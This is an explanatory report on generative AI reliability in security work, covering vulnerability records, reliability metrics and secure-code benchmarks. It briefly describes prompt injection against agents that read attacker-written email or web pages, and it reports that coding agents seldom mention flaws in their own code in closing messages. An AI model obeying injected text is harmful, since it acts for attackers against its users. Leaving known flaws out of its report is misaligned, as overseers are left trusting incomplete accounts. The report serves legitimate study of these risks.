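# How reliable generative AI is on security tasks, and what the vulnerability records show

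## What counts as a security task, a vulnerability and a reliable result

Generative AI systems produce text, code and other material in response to written instructions. Most of those used in security work are large language models, which learn patterns from very large collections of text and code. Programmers use them to write software, and security teams use them to search software for flaws and sort warnings of possible attacks. Some models now run as agents, which plan a job and carry it out over many steps, acting on real files, mailboxes and databases.

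Anyone who relies on generative AI for security tasks needs to know how often it is wrong and how likely people are to notice its mistakes. The chance of noticing matters as much as the error rate because a program with a security flaw usually works normally until someone attacks it.

### The tasks

Writing code is the most common of these tasks. A model can fail at it by writing a program that does not run, or one with a flaw that ordinary testing misses. For example, a login page may work for every legitimate user and still let an attacker in. The stricter studies therefore count a model's code as secure only if it both does what the user asked and passes security tests.

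Models also look for flaws in existing software and write fixes. A model can report a flaw that doesn't exist, miss a real one, or write a fix that passes the tests but leaves the underlying flaw in place.

Company security teams use models to sort alerts, help investigate suspicious activity and answer questions. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, while an attack that the model labels harmless may never reach an analyst.

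The remaining task is acting on data from strangers. An agent that reads incoming email or web pages will encounter text that an attacker wrote, and it may treat that text as instructions, a failure known as prompt injection. Hostile input makes this setting harder than ordinary office work.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) count a weakness as a vulnerability if exploiting it damages the secrecy or correctness of data, or the availability of a system. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws.

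The early steps mostly happen in private. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI in vulnerability research, describes the usual order. Somebody chooses a target, finds a flaw and proves that it is real, typically by triggering it. The finder reports it to the maintainer (the person or company responsible for the software), who checks the report, then writes, tests and releases a fix. Finders commonly allow 90 days before publishing the details, while the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme, allows 120. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that, for flaws that were fixed, the median wait each year from 2016 to 2026 was between 96 and 119 days.

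The flaw gets a CVE record, a public entry with a unique number, around the time it is disclosed. The organisation that publishes the record, called an issuer or CNA, may be a software company, an open-source project, a research group or a government team. The CVE Program gives the first opportunity to act to the issuer whose remit fits best, often the product's supplier. An issuer that discloses a CVE number must publish the record within 72 hours. It should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and it must not base that decision solely on the product being AI.

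The record includes the type of weakness, normally as an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of weakness types. SQL injection, in which an attacker's text alters a database query, is CWE-89. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as High or Critical.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards institute NIST runs, copies in every CVE record. NIST used to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to all of them. After submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would add details only to priority records. It would also stop routinely giving its own severity score where the issuer had supplied one. According to SecurityWeek, priority records cover flaws that attackers have already exploited and flaws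 in software that federal agencies use or that an executive order defines as critical.

A vulnerability's severity is separate from whether anyone exploits it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), and its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each entry to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy. An unsuccessful attempt counts as exploitation, even against a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a demonstration of the attack do not count.

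All these steps came quickly for Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents in a visual interface. Its flaw CVE-2026-33017, which had a CVSS score of 9.3, let an outsider run code on a Langflow server without logging in. According to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*, the advisory appeared on 17 March 2026 and attackers were scanning for vulnerable copies about 20 hours later. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that the security company Sysdig detected exploit attempts against its honeypots on 18 March. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 25 March and, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026), gave federal agencies until 8 April to apply the fix. SC Media says the fix is in version 1.9.0.

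Most recorded flaws are never exploited, as far as CISA can tell. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the catalogue in the year to 27 November, while Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October alone. That is well under one addition per hundred new records, though the ratio is rough because some additions concern older flaws. The listed flaws do not all have high scores. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, describes four flaws that were added to KEV on 20 November. Three scored 9.8, and one, in an SAP product, scored 6.5. A directive that CISA (2026) issued in June therefore uses four tests of urgency, which ExecutiveGov lists: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give.

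A released fix protects a machine only after someone installs it. Lbath and colleagues note that a fix for client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in companies.

### Three counts that people confuse

The phrase "AI vulnerability" can mean at least three things. The first is a flaw in an AI tool itself, as in the Langflow case. The second is an AI-written flaw, which is in ordinary software whose code an AI system produced. For example, a coding assistant might build a shop's search box and leave it open to SQL injection. The third is an AI-found flaw, which may be in any software, whoever wrote it. Google's Big Sleep agent has reported such flaws in real-world code since 2024.

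A single flaw can belong to all three categories, for example if an AI system discovers a hole in an agent framework whose code an AI assistant wrote. But the three counts measure different things. More flaws in AI tools may mean that the tools are badly built, or only that there are more tools and more people examining them. A rise in AI-found flaws reflects better searching and is partly good news, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can fix it. Only the count of AI-written flaws helps show whether coding assistants make software less safe.

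The different meanings of "AI vulnerability" are easy to confuse. Lbath and colleagues found 268 CVE records from 2025 that credit an AI system with the discovery, and 2,290 from January to October 2026. These figures count only flaws credited to AI discovery. A newspaper could truthfully report them as an eightfold rise in "AI vulnerabilities", but most readers would wrongly picture broken AI products or careless machine-written code. Both figures are also lower bounds on the flaws AI found, because most records name no tool.

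Real headlines also use the term loosely. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers seven additions to KEV. One affected product, LiteLLM, fits the headline because it passes requests to language models, but another comes from SonicWall, which makes firewalls.

Researchers who search by keyword run into the same difficulty. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's database of flaws in open-source packages and collected 295 entries, called advisories, that matched terms such as "llm" or "openai". Advisories have no field for AI involvement, so the researchers had to check the packages by hand. They found that 35 of the advisories, about one in eight, affected software whose function had nothing to do with language models.

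Flaws that AI introduces into code are the hardest to count. A vulnerability record can credit the finder, but flawed code seldom identifies the assistant that wrote it. Many of these flaws will never have a record, because the CVE Program tells issuers not to assign CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available. This rule excludes the tools that companies now build with AI for their own staff.

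### Reliability and average accuracy

Reliability here means that a model gets a task right every time, even when somebody rewords the request or changes a detail that should make no difference. Getting 97% of answers right is not enough to show that a model is reliable. Its reliability also depends on how the errors are distributed and how many times in a row the user needs it to be right.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between average accuracy and consistency on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four, each an original with three close variants, and every model answered every question six times. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six averages 83% on it, but if four of those six answers are picked at random, the chance that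 all four are correct is only a third. The strictest score requires four correct answers on all four questions in a family, or 16 in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strictest score.

If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would answer correctly 16 times in a row only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher, which means that errors cluster on particular questions. Getting the same answer to a repeated request is therefore weaker reassurance than it seems, since the model may be repeating a mistake.

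The gap between the two scores applies to security work too, but 85.8% is not a success rate for that work. The questions are not security tasks, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had failed.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the reliability of agents into consistency, robustness (whether performance holds up under rewording and faulty tools), predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its success) and safety (how bad the failures are). It scores the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent can therefore be perfectly consistent and useless, though a user who knows which tasks it always fails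 can avoid giving it those tasks. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Averages also don't show how severe individual failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and recommends judging an agent's full sequence of actions as well as the final result.

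Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements. This is a large omission in security, where an attacker can choose the input and try again. If an agent resists a malicious instruction 99 times in 100, and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how often a tool that searches for flaws is wrong. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the tool reports. If a program has 50 flaws and a tool reports 20, of which 15 are real, the tool's precision is 75% and its recall is 30%. The same terms apply to alerts, with attacks in place of flaws.

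Low precision wastes time because someone has to read the false reports. Lbath and colleagues cite shares of confirmed reports ranging from about 5% in 2025 for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, to 97% for wolfSSL, an encryption library. Precision also depends on how rare real flaws are in the code being examined, so a figure from one project may not hold for another.

Low recall is much harder to detect than low precision. Nobody knows the total number of flaws in real software, so when a tool reports none, the code may have none or the tool may have missed them. Lbath and colleagues rate systems by precision because a reviewer can check every flaw a tool reports, but not the ones it missed. Measuring recall requires a test set in which the flaws are already known.

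### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled tests come closest to measuring how often a tool is wrong. Researchers give every model the same tasks with known answers and count the failures. The resulting failure rate applies to those tasks, which may be cleaner or smaller than real work, and it doesn't account for mistakes that a person might have caught.

In some experiments, researchers randomly assign developers to work with or without an AI assistant. These experiments can show whether the assistant changes the security of the finished code and whether its users spot bad suggestions. They are expensive, so they tend to be small and use short exercises.

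Studies of released code can find flaws that remained in real projects after whatever review the code had. However, it is hard to tell which lines an AI system wrote, and developers who use AI may differ from those who do not in ways that affect the result.

Public records such as CVE show which flaws were found and disclosed, and allow comparisons over many years. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because they do not count the code or tools that had no flaw. Their totals also rise when more people look for flaws.

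An incident report can prove that a certain failure happens outside the laboratory and describe the damage, but it cannot show how common the failure is, because victims may keep quiet and nobody files a report when nothing goes wrong.

Surveys record stated trust, which is how far people say they trust a tool. Reliance is how far they act on its output, with or without checking it, and is observed in their behaviour. A developer who says they distrust a tool may still accept most of its suggestions without reading them.

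For any of these, it matters who did the measuring. Lbath and colleagues grade evidence on AI systems at three levels: a claim by the system's developer, a claim with details that outsiders can check, and an independently confirmed result. In their review, the best results for finding flaws have been independently confirmed, while the best results for checking fixes rest mostly on the developers' own reports.

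## Tests of the code that models write

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues ran one of the earliest controlled tests of AI-written code. They gave GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, programming tasks where it was easy to make a dangerous mistake. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable, as Kadam recounts in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). Researchers still quote the figure, but it comes from a model several generations old and doesn't account for whether the programs worked. The better current tests run the code and check both whether it works and whether it is secure.

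### How researchers build a test

The researchers start from a weakness with a known fix, either a textbook mistake, such as opening whatever file a user names, or a real vulnerability from a project's history. They then write a task that describes what the code should do but doesn't mention security, because people who ask for a feature usually expect it to be safe without saying so.

One task in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is to write a service that connects storage drives to a server. The specification gives the system command that the service must run but leaves open how to launch it. The service can connect the drive by passing the command to the system either as a single string of text or as a list of separate arguments, but only the single string lets an attacker add a command of their own.

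The researchers then prepare two sets of tests, which the model never sees. Functional tests give the program normal input and check the results, while security tests give it hostile input and check whether the attack works. Before using the tests, the researchers run both sets on a vulnerable version of the code, which should pass only the functional tests, and on a fixed version, which should pass both sets. If the fixed version fails, the task may be impossible, and if the vulnerable version passes the security tests, those tests are missing the flaw.

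The model then writes its code, and the researchers record whether the code passes each set of tests. The code must pass both sets, because a program that does nothing would pass every security test.

### Static analysis and dynamic tests

Many studies use static analysis instead of attacking the code. Static analysis checks code for insecure patterns without running it. It needs few resources, gives the same result every time and can examine parts of a program that no test reaches, as *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out. But it finds only what its rules describe. A dynamic security test runs the code on a hostile input and checks how the code behaves.

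Static analysis makes many errors on AI-written code. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two popular analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, with human reviewers, who checked 1,080 samples from GPT-4o for the weakness that each task targeted. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable samples, and 67% of its warnings were right. Semgrep found 54%, and 52% of its warnings were right. Of the samples that both tools flagged, 76% were vulnerable, but both tools flagged only 30% of the vulnerable samples.

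Semgrep still rated 60% of the samples as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Based on the published rates, it missed roughly 200 vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged about as many secure ones. A study that relied on Semgrep would have reported nearly the right share of secure samples while misjudging about a third of the programs.

Other published error rates vary widely. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) cites an earlier test of Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and human reviewers found it in 74%. It also cites a detector that caught 79% of the flaws people had found. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), even mature tools raise false alarms and miss flaws because they use the same fixed lists of risky inputs and operations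 whatever the application is for.

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) took 654 Python programs in which two analysers had found no flaws, and used an AI system to look for flaws and then attack them. The attacks worked fully or partly against 95 programs, or 14.5%. The rate for everyday software is probably lower, because these programs came from collections of risky and deliberately vulnerable code. But the system attacked only the programs in which it suspected a flaw, so it may have missed flaws in the rest.

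Reducing analysers' warnings is also a poor goal for making code secure. Kadam had the model Claude Opus 5.5 revise its code in response to analysers' warnings, for up to three rounds. The share of programs with at least one security warning fell from 43% to 14%, but the secure pass rate on two sets of tests that attack the running code rose by only 5 and 3 percentage points, both within the margin of error.

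A failed dynamic test is much stronger evidence of a flaw, because the attack worked. Passing shows only that the code withstood the attacks somebody thought to write, so even a dynamic test tends to overstate security. Wu and colleagues found that many tests in an existing collection of security tests searched the source text for a keyword or an error message, so vulnerable code could pass some of them if it contained the right comment.

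### The measures and a worked example

The standard formulas come from work on CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks in five languages. For each task, the model receives a function's name and inputs, a description of what the function should do, and the software libraries it may use, then fills in the function. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100 samples per task from almost every model they studied and defined the measures as follows, where n is the number of samples for a task, p is the number that work, b is the number that both work and are secure, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n.

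- func@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)
- func-sec@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)
- functionality-security gap at k = func@k − func-sec@k
- conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) / p

The fraction in func@k is the chance that k randomly chosen samples all fail, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one works. When k is 1, the formulas reduce to p/n and b/n, the ordinary functional and secure pass rates. For a group of tasks, the conditional vulnerability rate uses the totals of p and b across the group.

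Suppose a model writes 100 samples for one task. Of these, 90 work, and 60 of those are also secure. Then func@1 is 90%, func-sec@1 is 60%, and the gap is 30 percentage points. The conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of working samples that are vulnerable, is 30/90, or one third. This rate matters most to someone who has seen that the program works and is about to use it.

More samples make the gap look smaller. With two, func@2 is 99% and func-sec@2 is 84%, which halves the gap to 15 points. With ten, the chance that at least one sample both works and is secure is about 99.99%. A high score at a large k means that the model can write a secure version, but this does not help a user who takes the first version and cannot tell which of the ten is safe.

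### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

A benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in October 2026 tests coding agents on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 come from public CVE records. Security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code.

Each vulnerability, or scenario, yields three tasks, making 450 in all. In each task, the agent must write missing code from a specification. The smallest task removes only the functions around the flaw, typically about 94 lines. The middle one removes whole files, typically 480 lines. The largest removes a whole section of the project, or all of a small project, typically about 2,500 lines.

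To avoid giving away the answer, the builders deleted compiled copies of the missing code and the project's edit history, and cut off network access. An AI agent that had not seen the fix drafted the specifications, and a second agent and five human experts then removed hints in either direction. To check the security tests, the builders pasted each fix into the vulnerable code as a comment and confirmed that the code still failed.

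Each of six agents attempted every task once, at its model's highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Gap (points) | Vulnerable share of working code | Scenarios secured at all three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 66.0 | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4 | 72.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 67.3 | 75.4% | 8.0% |
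| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 65.8 | 75.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 55.6 | 75.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 74.9 | 82.0% | 2.0% |

Even for the best models, more than 70% of the working code was vulnerable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the narrowest gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure, but only because more of its code failed to work. Its working code was vulnerable as often as GLM-5.3's. The ranking of the top two models means little, since Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 113 tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol on 111, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of Fable's attempts.

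Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. One of the models tested, Qwen3.8-Max, also helped to write the tests and specifications. It finished third, so any advantage was probably small.

Models that succeeded at one scope often failed the same scenario at another. Claude Fable 5 wrote working, secure code at one or more scopes for 57 of the 150 scenarios, but at all three scopes for only 18. The models also succeeded on different tasks. At least one of the six wrote working, secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, but all six did so for only 19. Having a second model review the first model's code might therefore catch more flaws, although Wu and colleagues counted these successes afterwards and did not test such a review.

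Taking more steps didn't help much either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and secured the most tasks, and most models took about as many steps in their secure attempts as in their vulnerable ones.

#### Results by type of weakness

The type of weakness made a large difference. The figures below combine all six models.

| Weakness | Scenarios | Works and is secure | Vulnerable share of working code |
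|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety (reading or writing outside the proper memory) | 24 | 34.3% | 55.8% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% | 72.8% |
| Injection (input that the program runs as a command or query) | 40 | 23.9% | 72.3% |
| Deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data) | 7 | 19.0% | 80.3% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% | 80.1% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% | 82.9% |
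| Server-side request forgery (making a server fetch something it should not) | 7 | 2.4% | 97.3% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% | 99.2% |

The last two rows amount to three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each defence requires. One check beside the relevant line is often enough to prevent a memory error, and a careful programmer would include it anyway. Preventing information exposure requires a decision about who may see which data, which is never in the specification.

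A task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, shows the difference. The agent had to write code that fetches a file from an address the user supplies. The original fix confines the program to one folder. None of the six models added that restriction, so their code would read any file on the server that the program could open. A developer with the same specification might well have asked which files were off limits, but the agents had no way to ask anyone.

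#### A failure in detail

In another task, an agent running Kimi-K3 had to rebuild the part of a Java program that imports settings from an uploaded archive. The specification required the program to read each entry as YAML, a common text format for settings, and left the agent to choose how.

Kimi-K3 read 11 related files, wrote a 207-line class and found a way to compile it without network access. It then wrote its own tests, and found and fixed a bug that would have counted a damaged archive as a successful import. The final code passed all 33 of the model's own checks and all 14 hidden functional tests.

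Kimi-K3's code failed all four security tests because it used the default YAML reader, which creates whatever type of object the uploaded file names. A hostile file could therefore make the server create files or contact another computer. Kimi-K3's own tests had covered ordinary and damaged files but not malicious ones. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same mistake, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code did not compile. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose a restricted reader and passed every test.

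### Why the same models score so differently on different tests

Models do far better on some other tests. Kadam tested three leading closed models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon). Their secure pass rates were 73% to 75% on CWEval and 56% to 59% on BaxBench, a set of 392 tasks that each require writing the server side of a complete web application.

The choice of models does not explain the drop to 25% or less, because GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 were in both studies. In Kadam's study, they were among models with secure pass rates of 57% to 69% on CWEval, but they scored 16% to 22% on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was 13 points when Santos de Moura and colleagues tested it on CWEval and 64 points on the newer benchmark.

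Working as an agent does not explain the low security scores either. In *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, access to files and a command line, and its secure pass rate on CWEval rose from 60.5% to 91.6%.

#### Task size

CWEval solutions average 10 lines, while a BaxBench application has many parts, and all the necessary ones must work before anyone can test its security. Without agent tools, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini produced working code for 85% of CWEval tasks but only 53% of BaxBench tasks. The share of working code that was secure was similar, at 71% on CWEval and 65% on BaxBench. Most of the model's lower score on BaxBench therefore came from programs that didn't work.

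The Last Secure Code Benchmark shows the opposite pattern: most of the code works, but most of it is vulnerable. Larger tasks did not make the code less secure. GPT-5.6-Sol's secure pass rate rose from 20% when it filled in functions to 31% when it rebuilt a section of the project. Wu and colleagues suggest that when only a small piece is missing, the surrounding code steers the agent towards the original, flawed design. No model exceeded 25% even on the smallest tasks, so task size cannot be the main reason for the low scores.

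#### Choice of cases

CWEval uses short exercises built around known types of weakness. Other tests use parts of real projects where programmers have already made mistakes. SusVibes, for example, has 186 Python tasks taken from code changes that fixed a vulnerability, with solutions averaging 175 lines. According to Kadam, leading models' pass rates on these tasks were 38 to 44 percentage points higher for the functional tests than for the security tests.

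The Last Secure Code Benchmark favours difficult cases. The researchers ranked vulnerabilities from public projects by the size of the project and by how many files and lines the fix changed, then took the hardest in each language while covering every type of weakness. A model that failed three-quarters of these tasks would not necessarily introduce a flaw into three-quarters of ordinary programs, because many of those contain nothing as easy to get wrong.

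A model tested on a real project may also remember the original code. Wu and colleagues audited 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's published code, including the vulnerability. Models may therefore do worse on the benchmark than they would on a new program, which has no flawed original to remember.

#### What the tests demand

CWEval's security tests are designed to trigger one expected weakness in one function. A task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark has about seven security tests on average, and the code must pass them all. Some of these tests require the code to follow a rule that the specification leaves out, as in the LocalAI task.

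The test is a harsh measure of how well the agent follows instructions, since the agent did what the specification asked. But it realistically shows what happens when somebody requests a feature and accepts the first working version, because an attacker can exploit code that doesn't enforce the rule even if the specification never mentioned it.

### What a security reminder changes

To test whether asking for secure code helps, Wu and colleagues reran four of their six models on all 450 tasks with one extra sentence in the prompt, asking for code that was both functional and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

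| Model | Works and is secure, without reminder | With reminder | Change in share that works (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 |

A one-sentence security reminder raised the scores of three of the models by 16 to 22 points and barely reduced how often their code worked. These models could evidently write more secure code than they did without it. Even with the reminder, more than half of all tasks had no solution that was both working and secure. The three models' scores rose to about 50% on deserialization, path handling and memory safety, but stayed close to the bottom on information exposure and server-side request forgery. The reminder was a general request for security and did not specify which data were private.

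Other experiments suggest that the wording and the model both matter. Patir and colleagues found that a security prompt raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's secure pass rate on CWEval from 60.5% to 72.3%. Telling the model to criticise and rewrite its own code raised the share of working code that was secure from 71% to 96%, but the functional pass rate fell from 85% to 60%, which left the secure pass rate slightly below the original 60.5%. In one case the model used a stronger form of encryption than the task specified, and the test program could no longer decrypt the result.

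A more general instruction to write good code helped less. When Kadam named the desired quality in the prompt and took a single answer, the secure pass rate on CWEval fell by 1 to 9 points for three models and rose by 11 points for a fourth.

### How insecure code nearby affects new code

Agents usually add to existing software, some of which has security flaws. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether agents copy those flaws. The researchers gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the surrounding code, so any consistent difference in the results must come from that code.

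In one experiment, three agents wrote 96 web applications in folders beside other finished applications. The new application did not depend on its neighbours, and the instructions did not mention them. Insecure neighbours lowered the secure pass rate by an average of 3.4 points compared with agents working alone, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. Insecure neighbours made little consistent difference when their flaws could not occur in the new application.

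The effect was much larger in the other experiment, where five agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one in which it was insecure. The insecure code lowered the agents' success rates by 25 to 49 percentage points, 35 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

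For these C and C++ results, the researchers counted code as working if the project compiled, a weaker check than a full set of functional tests, and they tested for one known flaw per task. They also chose places where the project contained similar code to copy. The average of 35 points therefore applies to work that closely resembles existing code, and the first experiment is a better guide for new code that has no close match in the project.

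Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, a common request in professional work, widened the gap in success rates between secure and insecure surroundings to 39–55 points in the C and C++ tasks. A warning about copying bugs, or a general security reminder, narrowed it to 11–32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in secure surroundings and 68% of the time in insecure ones.

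Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review vulnerable C and C++ code that the agents had just written. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 70% of cases. When asked separately to explain their choices, they cited similar, equally flawed code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. These explanations agree with the experiment, though a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

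The models rarely warned users about vulnerable code without being asked. When their code contained the flaw, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never said in their closing messages that it might be there. Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. A separate request for a review would therefore catch many flaws that the agent leaves out of its closing message.

The design of a software library can have a similar influence. One CWEval weakness is failing to properly check the digital signature on a login token. Santos de Moura and colleagues found this flaw in 73% of working Go code and 71% of working C code, compared with 4% of working Python code. The Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted signing method before it reads a token, so almost every model named one.

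### Invented package names

Programs also depend on packages, which are ready-made software that programmers download from public collections. A language model sometimes names a package that does not exist. Usually the installation fails, but if somebody has published a malicious package under that name, the developer installs it.

The main tests in this section are not designed to measure the risk that a model will recommend packages that do not exist. CWEval specifies which libraries the model may use, and Wu and colleagues gave their agents no network access, so the agents could not download anything. A model could have a good secure pass rate on either test and still recommend such packages.

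## Whether newer models write safer code

Two research groups have given the same test to successive models, and their results seem to conflict. Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding software flaws, reported an average security pass rate of 55% in July 2025 and 56% a year later. In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues reported that the newest model in each of seven families wrote secure code more often than the first.

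Both results can be true. Veracode's average combines model families that have improved a great deal with others that have improved very little, and half of its tasks test weaknesses that most models already avoided in 2025.

### Veracode's yearly tests

Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes the test's 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of weakness. The weaknesses are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser) and log injection (an attacker adds false entries to a program's log).

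Each task gives the model one function with a gap and a comment describing the missing code, such as a database lookup. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then runs its own static analyser on the result to look for the targeted weakness. It doesn't check whether the code works, and code that fails to compile gets no security score. In a small sample that Veracode checked by hand, code almost never passed the security check merely because it didn't do what the comment described.

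The results by weakness hardly changed between the first report and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

| Weakness | Secure, July 2025 | Secure, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% |

A model that always avoids the first two weaknesses and never avoids the last two scores exactly 50%. Six of the 11 models that Veracode added in July 2026 scored between 50% and 53%. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 came next at 62%, according to *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026). Qwen3.7-max scored lowest, at 50%.

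Pass rates also vary by programming language. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gives rates of 62% for Python, 58% for C#, 57% for JavaScript and 29% for Java.

The headline averages don't match these breakdowns. Each weakness has 20 tasks, so if all the code compiles, the overall score should be the plain average of the four weakness rates. That average is about 48% for 2025 and 49% for 2026, below the headline 55% and 56%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) also gives averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose ones, and no mixture of those two groups can average 56%. Veracode describes no weighting that would explain the difference. The headline average may cover only the newest models, since the published scores of the 11 models are consistent with an average of about 56%, while the breakdowns may include older ones.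 The breakdowns still support the finding that little changed, because no weakness rate rose by more than about three points.

### Seven families over three stages

Santos de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum tested two families of closed models and five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They included three successive versions or stages of each family's flagship, and smaller models where these existed. Each of the 32 models wrote 100 programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, for a total of 380,800 programs. As in Veracode's test, the prompts didn't mention security, but these researchers ran the programs and attacked them.

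The table shows how much each flagship's functionality-security gap changed from its family's first stage, in percentage points for a single attempt. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

| Family | First and newest flagship | Change by middle stage | Change by newest stage | Stages that reason before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 | Middle and newest |
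| DeepSeek | V3, V4 Pro | −1.1 | −9.4 | None |
| MiniMax | M2.1, M3 | +1.0 | −5.6 | All |
| Qwen | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | +0.5 | −5.0 | First and newest |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −1.4 | −4.6 | All |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | +0.5 | −3.7 | All |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7 | Middle and newest |

The change was statistically significant by the newest stage for every model family except Google's. No family closed the gap, which ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

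The gap between functional and secure pass rates can hide progress, as it does in Google's results. The functional pass rate of its flagship Gemini model rose from 69% to 94%, and the secure pass rate rose by about as much, so the gap barely changed. But the share of working code that was vulnerable fell from about 44% to 30%, on the published figures, so Gemini's working code is safer to use than before.

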